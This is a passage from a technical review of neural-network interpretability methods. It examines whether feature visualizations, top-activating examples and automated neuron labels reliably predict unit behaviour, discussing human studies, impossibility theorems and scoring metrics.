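Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to judge how similar two images look to people.

Write *q*⁺ for the new photograph that activates the unit strongly and *q*⁻ for the one that activates it weakly. Let *s*⁺ be a photograph's average similarity to the strongly activating references, and *s*⁻ its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The program computes

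*D* = [*s*⁺(*q*⁺) − *s*⁻(*q*⁺)] − [*s*⁺(*q*⁻) − *s*⁻(*q*⁻)]

and turns *D* into a probability of choosing correctly, using an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when *D* is zero. Suppose *q*⁺ has similarities of 0.60 and 0.30 to the two sets, and *q*⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then *D* = 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. The researchers set the steepness of the curve with one constant, 0.16, fitted to human results for 5% of the units. Their formula multiplies *D* by this constant, but then no score could exceed about 0.65, and they report scores of 0.99. They presumably divide by it, which gives a probability of 92% in this example. The average over 20 such pairs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

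The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Random variation in the human results would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers also put the score to a strong test by using it to predict human results before collecting them. Among the untested units in two networks, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then ran the human test on them. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

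The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). Nine networks had been too few to reveal this pattern. Much of the difference between networks came from a group of units that scored barely above chance. Units in wider layers tended to score higher, and so did those in deeper layers, except near the two ends of the network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses related automatic measures of how clearly a set of examples shares a theme and whether the set mixes several themes.

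Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs as references for the large comparison, so it shows little about synthetic pictures. The unit's responses are used only to select the images, and the program then compares how those images look. If the top photographs all show cows on grass and the bottom ones show kitchens, the unit will get a high score whether it responds to the cow, the grass or the color green.

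People can sometimes predict a unit's activation from color alone. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, and its units appeared to depend heavily on color. If such a unit ranks photographs from green to red, people who look at the two sets of references can correctly pick the redder photograph without learning anything about how a trained network recognizes objects. The score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as training continued and the network's accuracy improved. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colors and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to interpret.

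### Answers by elimination

In many of these tests, people could also get the right answer by working out what a unit does not respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These show very little about what activates the unit, but participants could still see the weakly activating references. If those all showed corn, a participant could rule out the new photograph that contained corn.

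People still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83% and 80% on the two networks, which made ResNet-50 look slightly easier to interpret. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, so the order reverses. Knowing what a unit does not respond to is real knowledge about the unit, but people did not get it from the images that were supposed to show what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues could not have measured this effect because their control group saw no references.

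Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a second photograph. In one, people clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and an attribution map for each photograph. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

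Two of the transformers had learned from labeled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from large general collections and serve as a starting point for many tasks. The table gives the clicking score, the agreement between people's descriptions (higher means more similar), and people's confidence in their descriptions, from 1 to 5.

| Network | Training | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence |
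|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the label-trained network of similar size. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they did worst at clicking on it and agreed least about what its features were. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature, so there is good reason to test people's predictions instead of asking them for ratings.

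The clicking task is hard to score because nobody knows exactly where a feature is active. The researchers scored clicks against an attribution map, and a second attribution method ranked the networks in broadly the same order. They set the scale so that clicking a spot with average activation scores 50, which they call chance, but random clicks would average less than 50 on many maps. If a feature is active in a small area, most of the image has below-average activation. When 70% of the pixels are below average, random clicks score about 40 on average. This lowers scores for features with a small active area, so it can't explain why networks with more localized features scored higher.

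Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a network's performance on other tasks, but six networks are too few to show that. The correlations with classification accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60. These were about as strong as the correlation across 835 networks, but with only six they were not statistically significant.

Participants saw the synthetic picture, the photographs and the maps together, so the study can't show how much the synthetic picture contributed. Researchers could test this by omitting the synthetic picture for half of the participants.

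### Why some units are easier than others

If researchers could tell in advance which units people will understand from a picture, they could at least limit their claims to those units. Geirhos and colleagues tested the idea that simpler units should be easier to understand. If a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient is the same for every image, so the direction the optimizer follows from one photograph is also right for any other. The more the gradient changes direction as the image changes, the less a picture at the end of the optimizer's path shows about images near the start.

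They took 84 units of Inception-V1 for which the 2023 study had measured how well people predicted activations from synthetic pictures. For each unit, they started activation maximization from 20 strongly activating photographs, ran it for 512 steps, and measured the angle between successive gradients. Units whose gradients turned less at the start of the path were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, *p* = 0.001).

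Geirhos and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and it is weak. The correlation shrank as they included more of the path. A second measure, of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line between the first and last image, was not significantly related to human accuracy. They examined many path lengths, and the *p*-value for the early steps doesn't correct for that. Even at face value, a correlation of −0.36 explains only about 13% of the variation in how the units rank. The early steps may plausibly matter most, because the image is still close to a photograph there, but the result needs to be repeated on other networks with the number of steps fixed beforehand.

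For now, good results on some units don't show that the picture of another unit is reliable. VITAL's high accuracy on inner units, for example, was measured on only nine of them. To rely on a particular picture, a researcher has to test it on the unit it represents, with photographs from the whole range of that unit's activations.

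## How much does a unit's strongest input say about the rest of its behavior?

Using a feature visualization to predict how a unit responds to ordinary photographs means inferring its response to all other inputs from the one that activates it most. Geirhos and colleagues worked out when such predictions are guaranteed to succeed, and proved that for almost every kind of function there is no guarantee.

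### Two units with the same extremes

Suppose two units each have a single input *x*, say the amount of stripes in an image, and that both *x* and the units' activations lie between 0 and 1. Unit A's activation follows straight lines through (0, 0), (0.1, 0.95) and (1, 1), so a trace of stripes activates it almost fully. Unit B's activation follows straight lines through (0, 0), (0.9, 0.05) and (1, 1), so it stays low until the image is nearly all stripes.

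Both units have their minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and their maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so a method that shows only the extremes gives the same two pictures for both, one with no stripes and one full of them. At *x* = 0.5, however, unit A gives 0.95 + 0.05·(0.4/0.9), or about 0.97, and unit B gives 0.05·(0.5/0.9), or about 0.03. A viewer who has only the pictures must make the same prediction for both units, and any number they choose will be off by at least 0.47 for one of them. The two activations stay about 0.94 apart from *x* = 0.1 to *x* = 0.9, so the problem affects most of the input range.

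Neither unit is exotic. With rounded weights, they are

A(*x*) = 9.5·relu(*x*) − 9.44·relu(*x* − 0.1)

B(*x*) = 0.06·relu(*x*) + 9.44·relu(*x* − 0.9)

so a network needs only two simple units in an earlier layer to build either of them.

### What a decoder can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function *f* that turns an image, represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. They model a visualization as four pieces of information: the input where *f* is lowest, the input where it is highest, and the activations *f*min and *f*max at those two inputs. A decoder is anything that uses these four pieces to predict the activation for every other input, such as a formula, a computer program or a person looking at pictures.

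This model favors feature visualization by assuming that the optimizer finds the true maximum and minimum. In practice, the optimizer stops at a local peak, and papers often show no picture of the minimum.

As a baseline in Proposition 1, the decoder can ignore the pictures and predict the midpoint, (*f*min + *f*max)/2, for every input. The activation always lies between the two extremes, so this prediction is never off by more than half the range, (*f*max − *f*min)/2.

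According to Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee an error smaller than half the unit's range on every input, even if the user knows that the unit is a neural network, that it is piecewise affine (made of straight or flat pieces) or that it is monotonic (increasing a given input can only ever move the activation in one direction). For every decoder and every unit of one of these kinds, there is a unit of the same kind with the same extremes for which the decoder is off by at least half the range on some input.

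The proof uses a more extreme version of units A and B. One function stays at the minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs and then climbs to the maximum. The other climbs to the maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At that point, their activations are *f*min and *f*max. If the decoder predicts *p*, its two errors add up to at least the whole range:

|*f*min − *p*| + |*p* − *f*max| ≥ *f*max − *f*min

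so at least one of them is half the range or more. Strictly, the flat stretches create ties, since the first function reaches its minimum at many inputs, and the proof has to assume that the method reports the same one for both functions. Tilting the flat parts slightly removes the ties and lowers the guaranteed error by as little as one likes.

Both functions are monotonic and piecewise affine, and a large enough network can represent any piecewise affine function exactly, so this pair covers several kinds of unit. It also covers networks that fit their training data as well as possible. If the label at input *x* is 1 with probability *f*(*x*) and 0 otherwise, the best possible predictor outputs *f*(*x*), so for either function there is a dataset on which ideal training would produce it. Knowing that the network was trained therefore doesn't help a user who knows nothing about the data.

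Theorem 1 allows a decoder to be right about some units. A decoder that always predicts unit A's curve is exactly right whenever the unit is A. But the user can't tell from the extremes whether the prediction is right.

### Nearer the maximum or the minimum?

People rarely need an exact activation and may only want to know whether a photograph activates the unit strongly or weakly, which is closer to what participants judged in the human tests. Theorem 2 shows that this easier question has the same problem. For any decoder and any unit whose activation varies, there is a unit of the same kind with the same extremes that the decoder gets wrong on some input.

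In the example, "some input" covers most inputs, not just one that nobody will ever meet. Unit A is closer to its maximum than its minimum once *x* passes 0.05, while unit B is closer to its minimum until *x* reaches 0.95. They disagree on about 89% of the range, and at each of those inputs a decoder is wrong about one of them. If inputs are spread evenly, every decoder is therefore wrong on at least 44% of them for one of the two units, slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

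### What if the user knows more about the unit?

Geirhos and colleagues consider ten kinds of function, from one with no assumptions to one with a very strong assumption. In this table, "yes" means that a single decoder is right for every unit of that kind and every input.

| What the user knows about the unit | Can the user predict its activation within any small error? | Can the user tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
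|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate *L* | No | Only for small *L* |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
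| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex function with a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1 can't rise above the diagonal *y* = *x*, which rules out unit A. Theorem 3 therefore gives a weaker bound: for some convex unit, the decoder's error is at least a quarter of the range, instead of half. The proof compares the diagonal with a function that stays at 0 until *x* = 1/2, where the two are half the range apart.

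The quarter is only a lower limit on the error, and convexity helps less than that figure suggests. Unit B and the diagonal are both convex, but at *x* = 0.9 they give 0.05 and 0.9, so any prediction is off by at least 0.425 for one of them. Moving B's bend closer to 1 brings this bound as close to 0.5 as one likes. Convexity helps near the minimum. At *x* = 0.2, the activation must lie between 0 and 0.2, so a guess of 0.1 is off by at most 0.1.

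The rate *L*, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how much the activation can change for a given change in the input. In the one-input example, the activation starts at 0 and must reach 1, so at *x* = 0.5 it can't be above *L*/2 or below 1 − *L*/2. If *L* = 1.2, the activation there lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so a guess of 0.5 is off by at most 0.1. The user can also tell which extreme the activation is nearer to, except when *x* is between about 0.42 and 0.58. If *L* = 2, the limits at *x* = 0.5 are 0 and 1, so knowing *L* doesn't help there. Theorem 4 shows that knowing *L* doesn't improve on guessing the midpoint if *L* is at least twice the average slope between the two extremes. If *L* is smaller, some uncertainty remains when the extremes lie inside the input range, because the activation can reverse direction beyond them.

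Image networks are usually far too sensitive for this to help. An adversarial change of at most 8 levels out of 255 per pixel can move a class probability from 0.1 to 0.9. If the distance between images is the largest change in any pixel, *L* is then at least 0.8/(8/255), or about 25. If the probability ranges from 0 to 1 and some pixel is black in one extreme image and white in the other, *L* is useful only if it is below 2.

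Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity, and visualizations and photographs then activate units to more similar degrees. But it evidently doesn't make the network smooth enough for its visualizations to be reliable. Geirhos and colleagues modified an adversarially trained ResNet-50 so that the visualizations of all the units in a layer looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy fell by only 0.14 percentage points.

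### Even a weighted sum can be ambiguous

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, it is a straight line, so its two extremes determine it completely, but with two inputs they may not. Suppose one unit computes 0.9·stripes + 0.1·dots and another computes 0.1·stripes + 0.9·dots, where stripes and dots each range from 0 to 1. Both units are lowest for a blank image and highest for an image with stripes and dots at full strength, so the pictures of their extremes are the same. But an image with full-strength stripes and no dots activates the first unit at 0.9 and the second at 0.1.

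The paper's proof treats a minimum at the blank image as a case in which the user can recover the function exactly, but this pair shows that the user can't always do so. The theorem still holds because it depends on a different pair of functions, whose extremes lie at opposite corners of the square of possible inputs.

The ambiguity comes from the limits on the inputs, which let the optimizer raise both patterns as far as it can, however little one of them matters. If it instead had to maximize the activation with a fixed total for stripes² + dots², the stripes would be nine times as strong as the dots in the first unit's picture, and the dots nine times as strong as the stripes in the second's. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a penalty could make an affine unit predictable. The constraint makes the picture more informative in this case because the user already knows that the unit is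 affine. For a unit whose form is unknown, the same ratio could mean something else.

### Are trained networks kinder?

All these results concern the worst case. They show that misleading units exist, but not how often training produces them. If nearly all trained units behaved like unit A, a viewer who assumed that every unit did would seldom be wrong, and the theorems would still be true.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, and that each belongs to a large family of similar functions. They concede that some training data may make such functions more likely than others. Settling the matter would require knowing which networks training tends to produce from realistic data, which they leave as an open problem.

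The reply shows that the counterexamples are too simple to dismiss as oddities. It doesn't show that they are common, since functions that cause no trouble, such as a straight line, are simple too. The theorems are best read as putting the burden of proof on anyone who uses the picture to predict how the unit responds to other inputs. They don't contradict the weaker claim that the picture shows what activates the unit most.

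People do better than chance in the tests with two photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the theory allows for this, because a particular person's way of reading pictures can suit a particular unit. For every unit on which that way of reading succeeds, there is another on which it fails, so a viewer who is well above chance on one would be well below chance on the other. In practice, this lowers the viewer's overall score only if training produces units of the second kind. If nine trained units in ten resembled A and one resembled B, a viewer who always assumed A would do very well overall, but wouldn't know in advance which unit was the exception.

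The tests were also easier than the question in Theorem 2, because both photographs came from the ends of the unit's range, where Units A and B differ little. Both units give at most 0.19 within 0.02 of the lower end of the input range, and at least 0.81 within 0.02 of the upper end. When the photographs came from slightly less extreme activations, people's accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance, as one would expect if trained units differ in ways that don't show at the extremes.

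The method works better on the brain-response network. The face-area pictures that Bladon and Bent made would lead a viewer to the right conclusion, even though tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can send the optimizer along different paths from the same starting image. But the pictures don't show how the predicted response varies between a faint face and a clear one.

### Below the peak in trained units

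*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) looks directly at what trained units do when their activation is below its peak. Oikarinen and Weng set the activation of each channel in a ResNet-50 to zero, one channel at a time, and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each of 50,000 photographs. They then added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the photographs that activated the channel most.

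| Photographs included, strongest first | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The photographs that activate a channel most strongly matter more than average ones, but they account for little of its effect on the network. Setting activations to zero probably exaggerates how evenly that effect is spread across photographs. If a channel's usual activation is 0.4, zeroing it disturbs the network on almost every photograph, including those where the channel is not responding to anything in particular. Replacing each activation with the channel's average would avoid some of this disturbance.

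The top photographs' small share of the effect matters because the weaker photographs often show something different. One of the network's channels responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones, so a description based on its top photographs leaves out the dogs. Another channel's top photographs are a better guide because it responds to birds at every level, though the kind of bird varies.

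Oikarinen and Weng also tested how well descriptions predict a unit's behavior across the whole range of activations. The best earlier method they tested describes a unit from the 100 photographs that activate it most. In a late layer of ResNet-50, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the real activations. Their own method, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts fitted to photographs from the whole range, reached 0.38. Part of the improvement may come from using more concepts. Even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activations.

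Language models show a similar pattern. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) sorted texts by topic and recorded how strongly each topic activated single units. For each topic, a unit's activations formed roughly a bell curve. In the units that responded most strongly to a topic, the curves for different topics had different centers and overlapped little. They overlapped more in other units and in early layers. One unit in a Llama model responded mainly to science and technology. Texts near the center of its range were about computer chips, while those near the upper edge combined technology and business, such as Wi-Fi subscription plans. A researcher who read only the texts from the upper edge might have concluded that the unit responded mainly to business.

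These examples are few and hand-picked, but an intervention supports the general point. Haider and colleagues suppressed a unit only when its activation fell within the range for one topic. This did less damage to other topics than switching the unit off entirely, by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 on Llama. If activation levels were unrelated to topic, limiting the intervention to one range would not have spared the other topics in particular.

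### Knowledge that would help

Measurements at several activation levels give information that the extremes don't. A single measurement at *x* = 0.5 distinguishes unit A from unit B. If a user knows that a one-input unit is continuous and monotonic, and where its activation reaches a quarter, a half and three quarters of its range, they can estimate its activation at any input to within an eighth of the range. Without monotonicity, the activation between the measured points could be anywhere in the range. With thousands of pixels, there is also no single line along which to place the measurements, so examples from several levels may correct a description but can't guarantee that it is right.

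Further examples from the top of the range are not as useful. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently close to those peaks. Their argument therefore also applies to top-activating examples when the user has no others.

Knowing which inputs occur in practice can also make it possible to predict the rest of a unit's behavior from its strongest input. If natural images contained either almost no stripes or almost nothing but stripes, the difference between units A and B would hardly matter. The user would also need to know that the unit's strongest input is a natural image, which isn't true of the earlier unit with the unused dots term.

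Another possibility, which Geirhos and colleagues suggest, is to find structures that allow reliable predictions and design networks around them, for example by making units more linear. The ambiguous weighted sums show that linearity alone wouldn't be enough, and a network with a very small *L* might be too limited to perform its task well. Researchers would have to measure how much accuracy each design loses.

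The decoder has to guess because it is given only the extremes, but a researcher who has the network can often run the unit on the photographs in question and read off the activations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about attribution maps in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that some widely used attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, and they recommend defining the question concretely first. Once the question is clear, running the model many times can answer it better than a more complex explanation method.

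## Are real examples a safer guide than synthetic pictures?

Top-activating examples come from searching a large collection of natural inputs, so they need no optimizer. For a language network, the program records the unit's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word) and highlights the tokens with the highest values. Researchers use only a tiny part of the collection. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, one large project ran 50,000 texts through a language network and used the top 20 for each neuron, or 0.04%. Another method, used for comparison in *Circuit Insights* (2025), stores the 1,000 strongest activations and picks 15 of them at random.

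Real examples are free of the optimizer's artifacts. Suppose the two-input unit responds to stripes, and also to dots when there are more of them than any natural image contains. Its top real examples would contain nearly as many stripes as natural images ever do, and any natural amount of dots, so a viewer would correctly call it a stripe detector. The path comparison of Geirhos and colleagues doesn't count against real examples either, because it tests whether the network processes a picture the way it processes photographs. People also predict a unit's strong responses better from photographs than from synthetic pictures. But the examples still depend on which collection the researcher searched.

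### The same neuron in four collections of text

BERT, a language network from Google, turns a sentence into lists of numbers, each the activation of one neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text for the sentences that most activated its neurons. BERT had been trained on two of them, Wikipedia and a set of books. The other two were questions from the website Quora and a set of questions paired with sentences that might answer them. The top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to show a clear concept within each collection, but the concept differed between collections.

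To find out how common this was, annotators looked at each neuron's top sentences from one collection at a time and noted any pattern the sentences shared. They did the same for random directions (random mixtures of neurons) and for sentences picked at random. They reported patterns 80% of the time for neurons, 82% for random directions and 14% for random sentences. They found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

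One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of how much a sentence is about music and how much it is about money. In a collection of concert reviews, the amount about music varies a lot and the amount about money hardly varies, so the top sentences are all about music. In a collection of letters from banks, the top sentences are all about money. Each set is accurate for its collection, but neither shows that the neuron responds to both subjects.

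The second explanation is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings. The sentences farthest out in any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic. This would explain why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The third explanation is that annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there, but the 14% for random sentences suggests this accounts for only a small part of the result.

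The sentences did share something, and they did activate the neuron, but they don't show what the neuron detects in general. The result for random directions also means that a clear theme among the top examples is no evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. This may be less true of image networks. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al.) reports that random directions in those networks often seemed interpretable too, but less often than single neurons.

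Searching several collections reduces the risk of the illusion but can't rule it out, because another collection might reveal a different pattern. Results can also differ between collections without any illusion. A neuron that responds to legal terms in contracts and to nothing in particular in recipes may simply detect legal terms.

### Below the strongest examples

Within one collection, the strongest examples can share a theme that weaker ones lack, as with the ResNet-50 channel that responds to skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. Every unit also has ten strongest examples, even if it responds about equally to everything. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) therefore keeps a top example only if its activation is large compared with the unit's median. Varying this threshold from 4 to 12 hardly changed the quality of the resulting descriptions. But the filter only removes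 weak examples from the top set, and doesn't show what the unit responds to at lower activations.

To see how a unit behaves at every level, the researcher has to sample from the whole range of its activations. Clustered Compositional Explanations, for example, divides the range into five bands and describes each separately. Real examples make this possible because a dataset contains inputs at many levels, whereas an optimizer usually returns only inputs at one extreme. The researcher should also report how many inputs fall into each band. Suppose 99% of photographs activate a unit below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Showing ten photographs from each of five equal bands would give the impression that the unit is often strongly active. Ten photographs drawn at random would probably all come from the lowest band.

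Examples of activation don't show when a unit stays inactive. If a unit's top twenty texts all contain the word "stop", a reader still can't tell how often the word appears without activating the unit. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a language-model feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" fits all the activating texts but also many others, while "stop after don't" leaves out the texts with "won't". To find out that a label is too broad, a researcher has to try texts that fit it and see whether the feature stays inactive.

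### Testing what a label predicts

Networks have too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers now often use language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label each neuron in GPT-2 from the texts that activated it most. OpenAI published the labels for all 307,200 neurons. To score a label, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activation at each token from the label alone, then computed the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

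Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

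Only 64% of the inputs that fitted a label activated its neuron (precision), and the labels fitted only 50% of the inputs that did activate the neuron (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and also responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, the original score hardly predicted how well a label performed (correlation −0.1).

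The test counts any activation above zero, while the labels came from the strongest activations, so some of the low recall is expected. The correlation would also be low because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1. But neither point explains why a third of the inputs that fitted a label did not activate the neuron at all.

The original scores missed such errors because each score came from ten texts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001". But if one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

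### Checking the scores themselves

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring labels. Each compares a unit's activation on every input with a record of which inputs contain the labeled concept. The paper illustrates the problem with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds only to pets. The last column gives intersection over union (IoU), the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both.

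| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correct label is "pet", a label that is too broad, such as "animal", can have equally high recall, while one that is too narrow, such as "dog", can have equally high precision. In the usual human study, people judge whether a label fits the top-activating examples. This measures only recall, so a label as broad as "a photograph of something" would do very well.

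Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the labels for a unit's correct concept, so the concept becomes too narrow. The extra labels test adds the concept's label to random inputs until it covers twice as many, so the concept becomes too broad. Either change should lower the score. A scoring method passes if the score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

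Only five of the 18 metrics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarizes precision and recall over all cutoffs). Recall never fell in the extra labels test. Correlation fell for 99.9% of units when the researchers computed it on inputs sampled evenly from the whole dataset, but for only 60.3% when half the inputs were those that activated the unit most and half were random, as in the scoring by Bills and colleagues.

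Most failures came from units that respond rarely. Suppose a unit responds to 10 of 100,000 photographs, and a label covers those 10 and another 10. Half the photographs the label covers don't activate the unit, but the label's accuracy, the share of all photographs it gets right, is still 99.99%. This weakness of accuracy as a measure is serious for features of sparse autoencoders, because training pushes them to be inactive on most inputs.

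The researchers also tried the scoring methods on units whose correct label they knew, such as the class units of a classifier. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation scored 0.66 when the inputs were half top and half random. So the checks seem to predict which scores work in practice.

Scoring an explanation well requires knowing which inputs contain the concept, and labeling them is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check every photograph in a dataset for one label would cost about $600. The people they hired were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show a lizard, a single rater with that error rate would find about 43 of them and wrongly report a lizard in about 6,500 others.

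To solve this, they showed raters more of the photographs likely to affect the correlation most, based on the unit's activation and an automatic guess at whether the concept was present. The more they had favored a kind of photograph, the less weight they then gave to each answer about it. The mixture of top and random texts lacks this correction. Together with a better way of combining the raters' answers, the correction reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The best-performing labels came from the weighted-sum method of Oikarinen and Weng, who also worked on this study, so an independent comparison would be useful.

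### Scores that change with the examples

Even a sound formula can give unstable scores if the examples vary. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for about 250 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two language models. They repeated the scoring with different text collections, random draws of activating examples, label-writing models, and wordings of the same label. For each change, they measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A share of 1 means each feature keeps its score, and a share near 0 means the scores contain no stable information about individual features.

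The correlation-based score reached 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on the other when only the labels were reworded, but dropped to −0.02 and −0.05 when new examples were drawn from the same collection. With three of the four scoring methods, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The average over all features varied much less between draws, so readers of a paper that reports only averages would not see the problem.

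Values near zero can mean that the draws are very noisy or that the features hardly differ in how well a label can describe them. Either way, one draw isn't enough to identify the "most interpretable" features. The collections were also small, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each, and rare features might score more consistently with more text. Changing the collection had a similar effect, even between two general collections of web text, where specialized features are an unlikely explanation. This resembles the BERT result, except that here the score changed along with the apparent concept.

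*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) tries to make the choice of examples explicit. Its search for neurons that respond to a Python "for" loop uses a program that generates code containing such loops and varies everything else, such as names, length and nesting, at the rates found in 253,398 real files. The program also generates code in which the word "for" has another role, such as part of a comment. The difference between a neuron's average activations on the two sets is its response to the loop rather than the word. Repeating the process with new surrounding code shows how much of the result is noise, and shuffling the labels of the two sets shows what the calculation produces when there is nothing to find.

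This test is much more controlled than reading the top twenty texts, but it is also narrower. It can show that a neuron responds to loops, but a researcher would still need ordinary examples to discover that the same neuron also responds to recipes.

### Features that always occur together

No scoring method can distinguish two concepts that occur in exactly the same inputs. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass and no grass appears without a cow, the inputs that contain "cow" are the same ones that contain "grass". All 18 methods then give both labels the same score, even if the inputs are sampled from the whole range of activations.

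Olah and his co-authors proposed optimization for this situation. In one of their cases, the photographs suggested that a unit detected baseballs, while the synthetic picture raised the possibility that it detected stripes. In the two-input example, suppose a unit's activation equals the amount of stripes, and every natural image contains equal amounts of stripes and dots. The top examples are full of both. But the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere stripes are present, so an optimizer adds only stripes. Its picture is therefore a better guide than the real examples, which were the better guide in the case with the unused dots term.

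*Feature Visualization* places the two methods on one scale, with unconstrained optimization at one end and a search through a dataset at the other. In this view, the dataset is the strongest image prior because it allows only the pictures it contains. If a unit detects snakes and the dataset has none, its top examples might show garden hoses, while an optimizer could still produce something like a snake.

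However, synthetic pictures were no more helpful than photographs when people had to judge which part of a photograph mattered to a unit. Real examples are therefore the safer starting point for learning how a unit behaves on natural inputs, provided they come from several collections and activation levels. A synthetic picture can still suggest an alternative that the examples can't rule out, such as that the unit responds to stripes instead of baseballs. The researcher can then look for photographs that separate the two, such as striped shirts and baseballs with their stitching hidden, because a few of these would be more informative than another hundred photographs of ordinary baseballs.

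## Would the same explanation appear for an untrained network?

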